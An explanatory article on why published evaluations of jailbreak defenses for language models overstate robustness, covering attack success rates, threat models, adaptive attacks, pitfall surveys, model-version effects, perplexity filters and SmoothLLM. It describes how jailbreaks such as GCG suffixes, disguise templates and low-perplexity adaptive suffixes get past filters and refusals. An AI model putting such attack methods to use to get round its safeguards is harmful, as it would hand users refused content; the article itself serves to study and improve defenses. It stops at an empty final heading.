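# Methodological flaws in published evaluations of jailbreak defenses

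## What a jailbreak defense is and how it is tested

Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak defense is anything added to a model to stop jailbreaks, such as an instruction, extra training, a filter, or a monitor of the model's internal activity. Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2023, usually with an experiment in which almost every attack fails. Other researchers later attacked many of these defenses and got most of their harmful requests answered. Much of the difference comes from how the first teams ran their tests.

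Prompt injection is a related problem in which someone hides an instruction in material, such as a web page, that a model processes for someone else. Usage varies, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) classes jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. The distinction matters for testing because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually a victim in a prompt injection.

### Where a defense acts

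The simplest defenses change the prompt. A developer can add a safety instruction to the system prompt (the standing text the model receives ahead of the user's message), or a program can rewrite the user's message before it reaches the model.

Other defenses change the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The developer trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals, and may include attack prompts, a method called adversarial training. Some defenses leave the weights alone and work with the model's internal activity, the values it computes while producing a response. For example, a probe, a small classifier that reads those values, can interrupt a response that seems to be turning harmful. Filters sit outside the model and block suspicious prompts before they reach it or harmful responses before they reach the user.

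Surveys classify defenses differently. Luo and Han count six stages, while Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, use two classes: defenses that alter the model and defenses that surround it. Who can use a defense depends on where it acts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can still filter or modify them, whereas retraining and internal monitoring require access to the model itself. Retraining must also be repeated for each new model, and many of the other methods require extra computation on every request.

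No one has found a single defense that works best in every setting. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defenses, and they recommend combining defenses across stages. Mazeika and colleagues had argued for layered defenses two years earlier, reasoning that a jailbroken model can help its user get past an output filter by encoding its responses.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a team has built an input filter and wants to know whether it works. The team first needs harmful requests. Most papers take them from a public set:

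- AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, released, has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings. Later researchers found duplicates in it.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve images. Its makers reserve 410 for the final test and forbid tuning on them.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, has 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Just over half are new, and the rest come from older sets, AdvBench and HarmBench among them.

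A model will usually refuse these requests as they stand, so the team needs attacks that turn each request into a jailbreak. People write some attacks by hand, and other attacks use a second language model to rephrase the request. The best-known automated attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced along with AdvBench. GCG searches for a suffix that gets the model to comply when it is added to the end of a request. The suffix tends to look like gibberish. The search needs access to the model's weights because it uses gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. The finished suffix can also work on other models. Zou and colleagues optimized one on small open models and tried it on closed ones, where it succeeded on 47.4% of requests against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 1.8% against Anthropic's Claude 2.

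The team now sends the attack prompts to the model twice, once without the filter and once with it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum response length set at this step could shift an attack's measured success by up to 30% under the word-matching rules that early papers used for scoring. They also found that papers had not standardized this length.

A judge then decides which responses count as successful jailbreaks. The judge may be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. It usually receives the original harmful request and the response, and returns yes or no. Xu and colleagues explain that it does not receive the jailbreak prompt because the attack may have changed the wording so much that the judge could no longer match the response to the original intent. Judges both miss successful jailbreaks and count failed ones as successful, and the choice of judge can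 change the result considerably.

The headline number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which the judge finds that the attack worked. With n requests, and J(i) equal to 1 if the judge finds a successful jailbreak for request i and 0 if it does not:

ASR = [J(1) + J(2) + … + J(n)] / n

Say the team uses 50 requests. Against the unprotected model the attack succeeds on 40 of them, an ASR of 80%. With the filter in place it succeeds on 3, an ASR of 6%. (The formula assumes one attempt per request. Papers that allow several attempts count them in different ways, with different results.)

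An ASR of 6% is weak evidence of a good defense until the team has also tested harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, in its original configuration, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. A prompt-based defense can increase such refusals. In the same experiment, adding a protective system prompt to a Mistral model raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%. If the hypothetical filter above refuses 31 of 100 harmless requests, and the bare model only 2, then much of the low ASR comes from refusing too broadly.

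### Threat models and adaptive attacks

The invented result also depends on the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it can access and what resources it has. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and internal activity, while one with black-box access sees only outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that in either case the tester should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, since a developer cannot count on keeping the method secret.

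Threat models differ considerably across the jailbreak literature. Luo and Han consider black-box attackers who put the whole attack in a single message. Xu and colleagues include white-box attackers but exclude those who retrain the model or write the start of its response. A low attack success rate under one threat model does not guarantee a low rate under another.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the attack budget, meaning how many attempts, how much computing power or how many human hours the attacker may use. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reject artificial limits on computing power, since a system that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Luo and Han cap the number of queries because queries cost money and expose the attacker to detection. Both positions seem reasonable for their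 own cases, because a company can count the queries to its service but can't control how much computing an attacker does elsewhere.

Within a threat model, the tester can run either a static evaluation or an adaptive attack. A static evaluation uses prompts prepared in advance, typically ones that worked on the undefended model, and does not adapt them to the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defense and designs or revises the attack to defeat it. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack should come after the designers have fully specified the defense. If the designers then patch it, the attacker gets another turn.

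The 50 prompts used to test the filter, 3 of which succeeded, were written before the filter existed. An attacker who learns what the filter looks for might rewrite them and succeed on 35, an ASR of 70%. The original 6%, though correct for the old prompts, was therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker could do. Chao and colleagues warn that attacks carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR.

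Even without any added defense, the choice of attack can decide the result. Luo and Han sent the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three well-known templates that ask the model to play a persona succeeded on none of the requests, while the plain requests succeeded on 7% and a template that disguises the request succeeded on 98%. The disguise template was allowed 36 attempts per request and the persona templates only 5, but the plain requests reached only 8% with 36 attempts, so the extra attempts explain little of the gap. A tester whose fixed collection of attacks held only persona prompts would have concluded that GPT-4o was almost perfectly safe.

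### What research on image classifiers found

Researchers had faced the same problem earlier with image classifiers, which are programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers in that field report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly, so a broken defense scores near zero.

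Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks follow the gradient to find a change to the image that misleads the model. These defenses made the gradient missing, random or useless, so the attacks stalled even though misleading images still existed. Using attacks that worked around this problem, they broke six of the defenses completely and one partly. One defense resized and padded every image at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack that would cover more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimized over the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The two remaining defenses, both built on adversarial training, were as robust as their designers had claimed.

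Carlini and colleagues called tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and published guidance on better testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses from the main conferences and got past all of them. One was a network whose output jumps at the slightest change to the image, which leaves the attacker no usable gradient. They estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random variations of the image and used it to cut the network's accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

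This second round is more worrying for readers of jailbreak papers today. Most of the thirteen teams had run attacks that they described as adaptive, but often they had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues did better with existing techniques by giving each case more thought, and they concluded that this work cannot be automated. Defending image classifiers remains an unsolved problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which defenses are proposed and broken, and finds none that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

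### Why language models are harder to test

The problem of adversarial images was at least easy to state. The attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, commonly 8/255 of the brightness range, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, argues that every part of this problem has become harder with language models.

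Harm has no formal definition, so testers rely on a judge, often another language model, to decide whether a response is harmful. If a defense filters its outputs with the same model that later judges them, it will score perfectly because the judge has already approved every output that gets through. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker can try, since any text might elicit a harmful response. Finally, companies update many important models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

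The search for attacks has also become less reliable. Automated white-box attacks on image classifiers were stronger than anything people could devise, because pixels vary smoothly and gradients guide the search well. Gradients help much less with text, which is discrete, and Rando and colleagues wrote that the best attacks on language models often came from human experts. This weakens a check that earlier researchers relied on. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, recall that an attacker with no limit on changes to an image should always succeed, so a tester who fell short of 100% knew that something was wrong with the attack. Automated attacks on language models often fell short of 100% even with no defense present, so a tester cannot tell from a low ASR alone whether the defense is good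 or the attack is bad. Scripted attacks can come close to full success on an undefended model, as the 98% against GPT-4o shows, but only if the tester picks the right one.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context, while an image classifier must still be able to give every label when it is right. Rando and colleagues reply that people can ask for the same knowledge in many ways, for instance by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept this for the average attack but saw barely any improvement, as of 2025, against the best ones.

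### What a failed attack is worth

One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while failed attacks support the claim only to the extent that they were strong. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defense, while a defender must show that there is none. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million random trials has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but an attacker searches for it directly instead of sampling at random.

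A mathematical proof would avoid this problem. Some proofs exist for image classifiers, but they cover only very small changes to the image. Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar proofs for language models as long as nobody can define harm or set limits on what an attacker can do. The evidence for a jailbreak defense therefore consists almost entirely of failed attacks. The strength of that evidence depends on what the attackers knew about the defense, how large a budget they had, and how hard they tried to adapt their attacks to it.

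Most claims about defenses are numerical, so an attack refutes one only if it succeeds more often than the claim allows. An attack that succeeds on 1 request in 100 does not refute a claimed ASR of 5%. The attacker must also stay within the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues regard an attack from outside it as useful research, but do not count it as a break. A refuted claim does not make the underlying idea worthless. Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defenses, but allowed that some versions of the same techniques might still improve robustness if backed by a strong adaptive evaluation.

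## Two catalogues of pitfalls in security research

A test of a defense can be misleading for reasons other than a weak attack, such as unrepresentative data or the lack of a comparison with a simpler system. These problems are much older than jailbreaks. Security researchers have long used machine learning to detect malware and network intrusions, and two teams have read batches of published papers and counted the flaws in them. Both catalogues help in reading jailbreak defense papers, although neither team set out to study those.

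### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, by Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), provided the first count of pitfalls. It covered 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems, drawn from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences. Malware detection was the most common topic, and none of the papers dealt with jailbreaks. Two reviewers read each paper and resolved their disagreements with a third reviewer present. If they were still unsure, they gave the authors the benefit of the doubt.

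Arp and colleagues defined ten pitfalls, and it is easy to imagine each of them in a jailbreak defense paper:

| Pitfall | Meaning | Papers (of 30) | Hypothetical example in a jailbreak defense paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem well | 18 | A team tests only AdvBench requests and draws conclusions about harmful requests in general |
| Label inaccuracy | The labels that serve as correct answers are wrong or unstable | 3 | A judge mistakes harmful responses for refusals, and nobody checks a sample by hand |
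| Data snooping | The system learns from data that it would not have in practice | 17 | A team trains a filter on some prompts from an attack template and tests it on others from the same template |
| Spurious correlations | The system relies on features that separate the classes in the data but have nothing to do with the task | 6 | A filter learns to block long prompts because all the harmless prompts in the data are short |
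| Biased parameter selection | The system's final settings depend on the test data | 3 | A team picks the blocking threshold that gives the best result on the test prompts |
| Inappropriate baseline | The authors compare the system with few other methods or none | 6 | A team compares an elaborate defense with the undefended model but not with a one-sentence safety instruction |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measures ignore practical needs, such as a low rate of false alarms | 10 | A team reports the ASR but not the false refusals |
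| Base rate fallacy | The authors forget how rare attacks are when they interpret the results | 3 | A team calls a false refusal rate of 1% negligible, although nearly all real requests are harmless |
| Lab-only evaluation | The authors test only in the laboratory and do not discuss practical limits | 14 | A team tests single short messages and does not mention long conversations or running costs |
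| Inappropriate threat model | The authors do not consider attacks on the learning system itself | 5 | A team replays old jailbreak prompts and never tries an attacker who knows about the defense |

These counts cover only papers in which the pitfall affected the experiments throughout. If milder cases are included, sampling bias affected 27 papers and data snooping 22, while inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate measures each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the authors had discussed only 22% of the instances.

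The team also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of the 135 they contacted replied. The respondents agreed with the team's findings 63% of the time on average, but all of them accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls. In 2024 the team published a shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, with the same ten pitfalls and counts.

Data snooping can be hard to notice. It includes using the test set in preliminary experiments, training on data from a later period than the test data, and cleaning the data with information that a deployed system would not have. Arp and colleagues add that public datasets become less trustworthy with age, because researchers who know what is in a dataset design their methods around it. AdvBench, public since 2023, seems an obvious candidate for this problem.

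An inappropriate threat model takes a different form in jailbreak research than in malware detection. The designer of a malware detector can forget that malware writers will try to evade it. A paper about a jailbreak defense will always include some attacks, so the more likely mistake is to leave out attacks designed to break the new defense. Arp and colleagues say that in most cases researchers must assume an adaptive attacker, preferably one with white-box access.

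### A malware detector that learned where apps came from

Counting pitfalls does not show how much they matter, so Arp and colleagues also ran experiments. Their clearest example concerns Android malware. Researchers in that field often take apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of all its apps come from the official Google Play store, but 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus programs have flagged come from Chinese app markets. A dataset built without accounting for this will therefore draw most of its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malicious apps from Chinese markets.

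The team built two datasets to measure the effect. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first also had 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and the second had 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, so that an app's origin no longer indicated whether it was malicious. The team then trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using features from two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

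With the DREBIN features, the classifier detected 96.4% of malicious apps in the first dataset but only 84.6% in the second. With the OPSEQS features, the detection rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. The team found that the web address of the Google Play store was among the five features that counted most strongly toward classifying an app as harmless, which showed that the classifier had partly learned to tell one store from another.

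Accuracy, the share of all apps labeled correctly, shows little of this. With the DREBIN features, it fell from 99.4% to 98.0%. Ten of every eleven apps in the data were harmless, so a program that labeled every app harmless would have been right 91% of the time.

A jailbreak filter could go wrong in the same way if its harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, and later tests of prompt classifiers found shortcuts of this kind. The same remedy applies, so a tester can collect both kinds of prompt from the same source or look at which features the filter relies on.

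A method that relies on a shortcut in the data may still be useful. In another experiment, Arp and colleagues studied two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code. The test data came from a programming competition, where contestants paste the same personal template into every entry, even when they don't need it. Removing the unused code from the test files reduced the programs' accuracy by 48%. After the team retrained both programs on cleaned files, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original figure. The programs could recognize programming style, but had relied mostly on the templates when they were available.

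The experiments on baselines showed that simple methods can outperform neural networks. VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code, found 81.8% of the vulnerable snippets at a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. A linear classifier with one-eighteenth as many parameters found 96.3% at the same rate. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of many small neural networks, did worse at low false-alarm rates than a rule that only counted how many packets crossed the network in ten seconds. All normal traffic in the recorded data stopped when the attack began, so the packet count alone revealed the attack. Trying the simple method first would have shown that the test was too easy.

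### Nine pitfalls in research on language models

Arp, Quiring and Christian Wressnegger worked on both counts. For the second, *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that language models had introduced or made worse. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to the work, and found 72.

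Fifteen researchers did the reviewing. Two of them rated each paper independently and then compared notes, and a larger group decided the 25 ratings, out of 648, on which a pair could not agree. Evertz and colleagues used these nine pitfalls:

| Pitfall | Meaning | Papers (of 72) | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The authors train a model on internet data without checking for malicious material | 3 | 0 |
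| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels data or judges responses, and nobody validates its decisions | 8 | 5 |
| Data leakage | The training data include test data, or data not available in practice | 15 | 7 |
| Model collapse | The authors train a model on text from other language models, which can make its output worse and less varied | 10 | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 1 |
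| Context truncation | The input exceeds what the model can process at once, so part of it is lost | 14 | 6 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The authors give every model the same prompt, or one too vague for the task | 13 | 3 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors extend findings from the models they tested to others, often larger ones, without evidence | 14 | 3 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact version of the model | 53 | 0 |

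Again the table counts only papers that had the pitfall throughout. The reviewers also recorded pitfalls that affected part of a paper or were likely but impossible to confirm. On this wider definition, model ambiguity affected 62 papers, data leakage 47 and the surrogate fallacy 34. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors had discussed 15.7% of the instances. (The paper's percentages sometimes disagree with each other. Data leakage, for instance, affects 65.2% of papers in one passage and 57% in another, so the counts are safer to use.)

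The finding that every paper had a pitfall is less serious than it sounds, because it probably results largely from a strict rule. The reviewers recorded model ambiguity as fully present if a paper omitted even one relevant detail, such as the precision at which it ran a model. Many of the data leakage ratings are also guesses. In 27 of the 47 papers, the reviewers' only evidence was that the test data had been public before the model's developer finished collecting training data.

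The team's own experiments on leakage gave mixed results. When they put a fifth of the test set into the training data of a vulnerability detector, its score rose substantially, by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for signs that seven existing models had memorized a well-known public dataset of vulnerabilities. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 entries and asked for the rest, and none of the models reproduced a single one. This suggests that models do not always memorize public test data. Leakage matters for jailbreaks because a developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in a public benchmark, which would make the model look safer than it is.

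Reviewers agreed much more about some pitfalls than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they reached 0.77 for prompt sensitivity and 0.69 for model ambiguity, but only 0.28 for data leakage and 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy. The counts for the last two are therefore less certain.

Evertz and colleagues gave their reviewers specific instructions for papers on jailbreaks and similar attacks. Reviewers were to assign the label pitfall to a paper that relied on a language model to judge jailbreaks without further checks, and the prompt pitfall to one that tested a model's resistance to attack under only a generic system prompt, such as one telling the model to be a helpful assistant. Their example of the surrogate fallacy was a claim that an attack would work on much larger commercial models because it worked on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.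 The same error is possible with defenses, where it is arguably more harmful because a company might rely on the claim.

### How much the model version matters

To show why exact versions matter, Evertz and colleagues ran a simple test they call the secret-key game. The system prompt contains a secret key and tells the model never to reveal it. An attacker, acting as the user, succeeds if the model's response contains the key. The team made 1,000 attempts on each model, spread evenly over 16 types of attack, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and meaningless suffixes like those of GCG. The game is only a rough stand-in for a jailbreak test, because revealing a key is not the same as producing harmful content, but it needs no judge to decide whether an attack succeeded.

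OpenAI releases dated versions, or snapshots, of its models under a common name. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time on the January 2024 snapshot. If a paper specifies only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which snapshot was used. Suppose a team measured the undefended model on the later snapshot and unknowingly tested its defense on the earlier one. Xu and colleagues define a defense success rate as the fraction by which a defense reduces the ASR, so the team could report a success rate of 71% for a defense that did nothing.

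Other models varied less between snapshots. The three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 1.81% to 2.31%, and the two of GPT-4 were at 8.05% and 9.56%. With 1,000 attempts per snapshot, these differences, which Evertz and colleagues call notable, could easily be due to chance, but the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo is far too large for that.

Open models have a similar problem because people often run compressed copies of them. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory at some cost in precision. The team tested copies from two sources: Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and TheBloke, a developer who publishes compressed models. The attack success rates include these:

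| Model and source | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Not compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. That is true of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but the Ollama copy of Llama 2 was hardest to attack at 2 bits. More strikingly, two copies of CodeLlama from different sources, both at 8 bits, had attack success rates of 14.3% and 63.3%. Another team could therefore fail to reproduce a paper's baseline even if the paper reports the model's name, size and precision.

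The experiment also shows the danger of generalizing from small models to large ones. The attacks succeeded in about a fifth of attempts against the uncompressed Llama 3.1, but in 1% or fewer against every snapshot of GPT-4o. A defense that halved the success rate on the small model might be useful there, but that result would be almost no evidence of how well it protects a model that already resists nearly all of these attacks. Testing the defense on such a model would require different attacks.

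Model versions also matter for the other parts of an evaluation, since many filters and judges are language models. Evertz and colleagues tested a related use, a published method for detecting hateful posts whose paper identified the model only as GPT-4. The method found 82% of the hateful posts with one GPT-4 snapshot and 41% with a later one, which applied a stricter definition of hate and raised fewer false alarms. If a jailbreak judge changed in the same way between two experiments, the ASR would fall and the defense would appear to have improved.

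### No count for jailbreak defenses alone

These figures cannot be read as error rates for jailbreak defense papers. Evertz and colleagues deliberately report only totals, not which paper had which pitfall. Of their 72 papers, 34 use language models as tools, for example to find or repair vulnerabilities, and the other 38 concern the security and safety of the models themselves. Five papers have "jailbreak" or "jailbreaking" in their titles, and all five devise or study attacks. No title in the sample shows that a paper's main purpose is to propose a jailbreak defense.

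The nine pitfalls also do not include the lack of an adaptive attack, the problem that did the most damage to defenses for image classifiers. A paper could avoid all nine while testing its defense only on old prompts. False refusals and weak baselines are missing as well. Evertz and colleagues intended their list to complement earlier ones, so these omissions are not really a fault, but a reader who wants to check a defense paper needs both catalogues.

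Nobody appears to have published a count of methodological flaws in jailbreak defense papers alone. The nearest attempts cover other material or very few papers. Xu and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks. By their count, 20 judged attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone, and only 5 considered whether a defense preserved the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks. This gap is discouraging because most of these works set the standards for testing, but it doesn't show how the designers of individual defenses tested them.

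Two papers come closer to counting these flaws, but they cover prompt injection. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) names four defenses whose designers ran no adaptive attack, but doesn't say how many papers its authors checked. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) applies the catalogue of Arp and colleagues to defenses for models that use outside tools. Of the six published systems it compares, three had a usable false-alarm rate, each measured under different conditions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers jailbreaks, but its authors chose the twelve defenses they attacked, so the results cannot show how common a flaw is across the literature.

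## Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM, tested on one kind of attack

Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM, two of the earliest jailbreak defenses, appeared in 2023, within a few months of GCG, an attack that adds a machine-generated suffix to a harmful request. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. SmoothLLM adds random typos to a prompt and checks whether the model still gives a harmful response. Each stopped nearly every GCG suffix in early tests. Both are now mostly of historical interest, although researchers still try new attacks against them, as in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026). Their early tests are the clearest example of a common flaw: the testers generated most of the attack prompts themselves, largely with one method.

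### How a perplexity filter works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)] )

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so the filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

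Averaging can partly hide a suffix. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20, and the 20 tokens of gibberish after it have a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of only about 316. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and rejecting the prompt if any stretch is too improbable.

### Two tests of the filter

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran the public GCG code at its default settings on Vicuna, an open chat model. They produced 1,407 attack prompts from 67 harmful requests and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some of the roughly 175,000 harmless prompts they collected scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short phrases, code and text in other languages. A perplexity threshold alone would have blocked too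 many harmless prompts, so they trained a small classifier on perplexity and length.

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. It still scored 94.2% on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, because GCG prompts made up 94% of the attacks. With equal numbers of the two kinds and the same detection rates, it would have caught just under half of all attacks. Alon and Kamfonas reported the failure on human-written jailbreaks in their introduction and conclusion, and noted that perplexity would be no use against attacks as fluent as human text.

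In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) wanted to see how well standard defenses worked rather than promote a new one. They optimized GCG suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on five models. Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% to Guanaco. No more than 1% of the attack prompts passed either the plain or the windowed perplexity filter on any model. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter 9%. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one harmless request in ten untenable.

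They also tried an adaptive attack, in which GCG searched for suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity. With a moderate weight on low perplexity, these suffixes nearly always got past the plain filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. A higher weight made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, with 52% of the attacks then working on the model and 32% passing the windowed filter.

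This was a serious attempt, but it mainly showed that GCG was bad at writing fluent text. People were already writing fluent jailbreaks by hand, and Jain and colleagues limited their study to attacks made by optimizers. They acknowledged that the weakness of these optimizers "may rapidly change in the future".

### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. Changing a small share of a suffix's characters usually stops it from working. Their defense handles each prompt as follows:

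1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q percent of the characters in each. It can swap scattered characters for random ones, insert extra characters, or overwrite one continuous patch.
2. It sends every copy to the model and collects N responses.
3. A judge decides whether each response is a successful jailbreak.
4. If more than half are, the defense returns one of the harmful responses. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

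The changes can fall anywhere, because the defense does not know whether a prompt has a suffix or where it starts.

Robey and colleagues generated GCG suffixes for the AdvBench requests on Vicuna and Llama 2. Without a defense, the suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. When SmoothLLM swapped characters in more than six copies of each prompt, the attack success rate fell below 1% on both models.

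The typing errors also make harmless prompts harder to understand. Llama 2 normally scored 76.7% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%. The paper's main text gives 70.3% with SmoothLLM, but that used patches and 20 copies. The score was 62.1% with swaps and ten copies, which is closer to the settings that gave the lowest ASRs.

Robey and colleagues presented this loss as a limitation and proposed a variant that responds to the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. As they describe it, the variant would pass a GCG prompt to the model unaltered whenever the altered copies failed to jailbreak the model. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero ASR they report for the variant.

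### The guarantee and its revision

SmoothLLM came with a mathematical guarantee, which is unusual for a jailbreak defense. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. For a k-unstable suffix, this is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies fail, so its success probability (DSP) is:

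DSP = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, ten copies stop the attack 99.4% of the time. But voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely. If an attack survives most typing errors, so that α is 0.2, a single copy stops it 20% of the time and ten copies only 3.3%. (The paper's formula for α itself contains a counting error, which the 2025 revision described below does not repeat.)

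The guarantee therefore depends on whether real attacks are k-unstable. Robey and colleagues called this a simplifying assumption, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the guarantee with the same assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that success declines gradually as more characters change. They fitted the curve

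ASR(k) ≈ a × e⁻ᵇᵏ + c

where k is the number of changed characters and a, b and c depend on the model, the attack and the type of change. When they overwrote a patch of ten characters in GCG suffixes for Llama 2, the fitted ASR was still about 10%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original assumption overly conservative, but "optimistic" seems the better word, since it treats attacks as harmless when some of them still work.

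Kumarappan and Mehrotra's revised guarantee assumes only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. Setting ε to zero restores the original assumption. A company would measure ε on known attacks, then calculate how many copies it needs. The revised assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on the attacks used to measure ε. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until it works, was more resistant to character changes than GCG and so needs a larger k or ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defense, and they warn that their fitted curves may not apply to other models or attacks.

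### Results against fluent attacks

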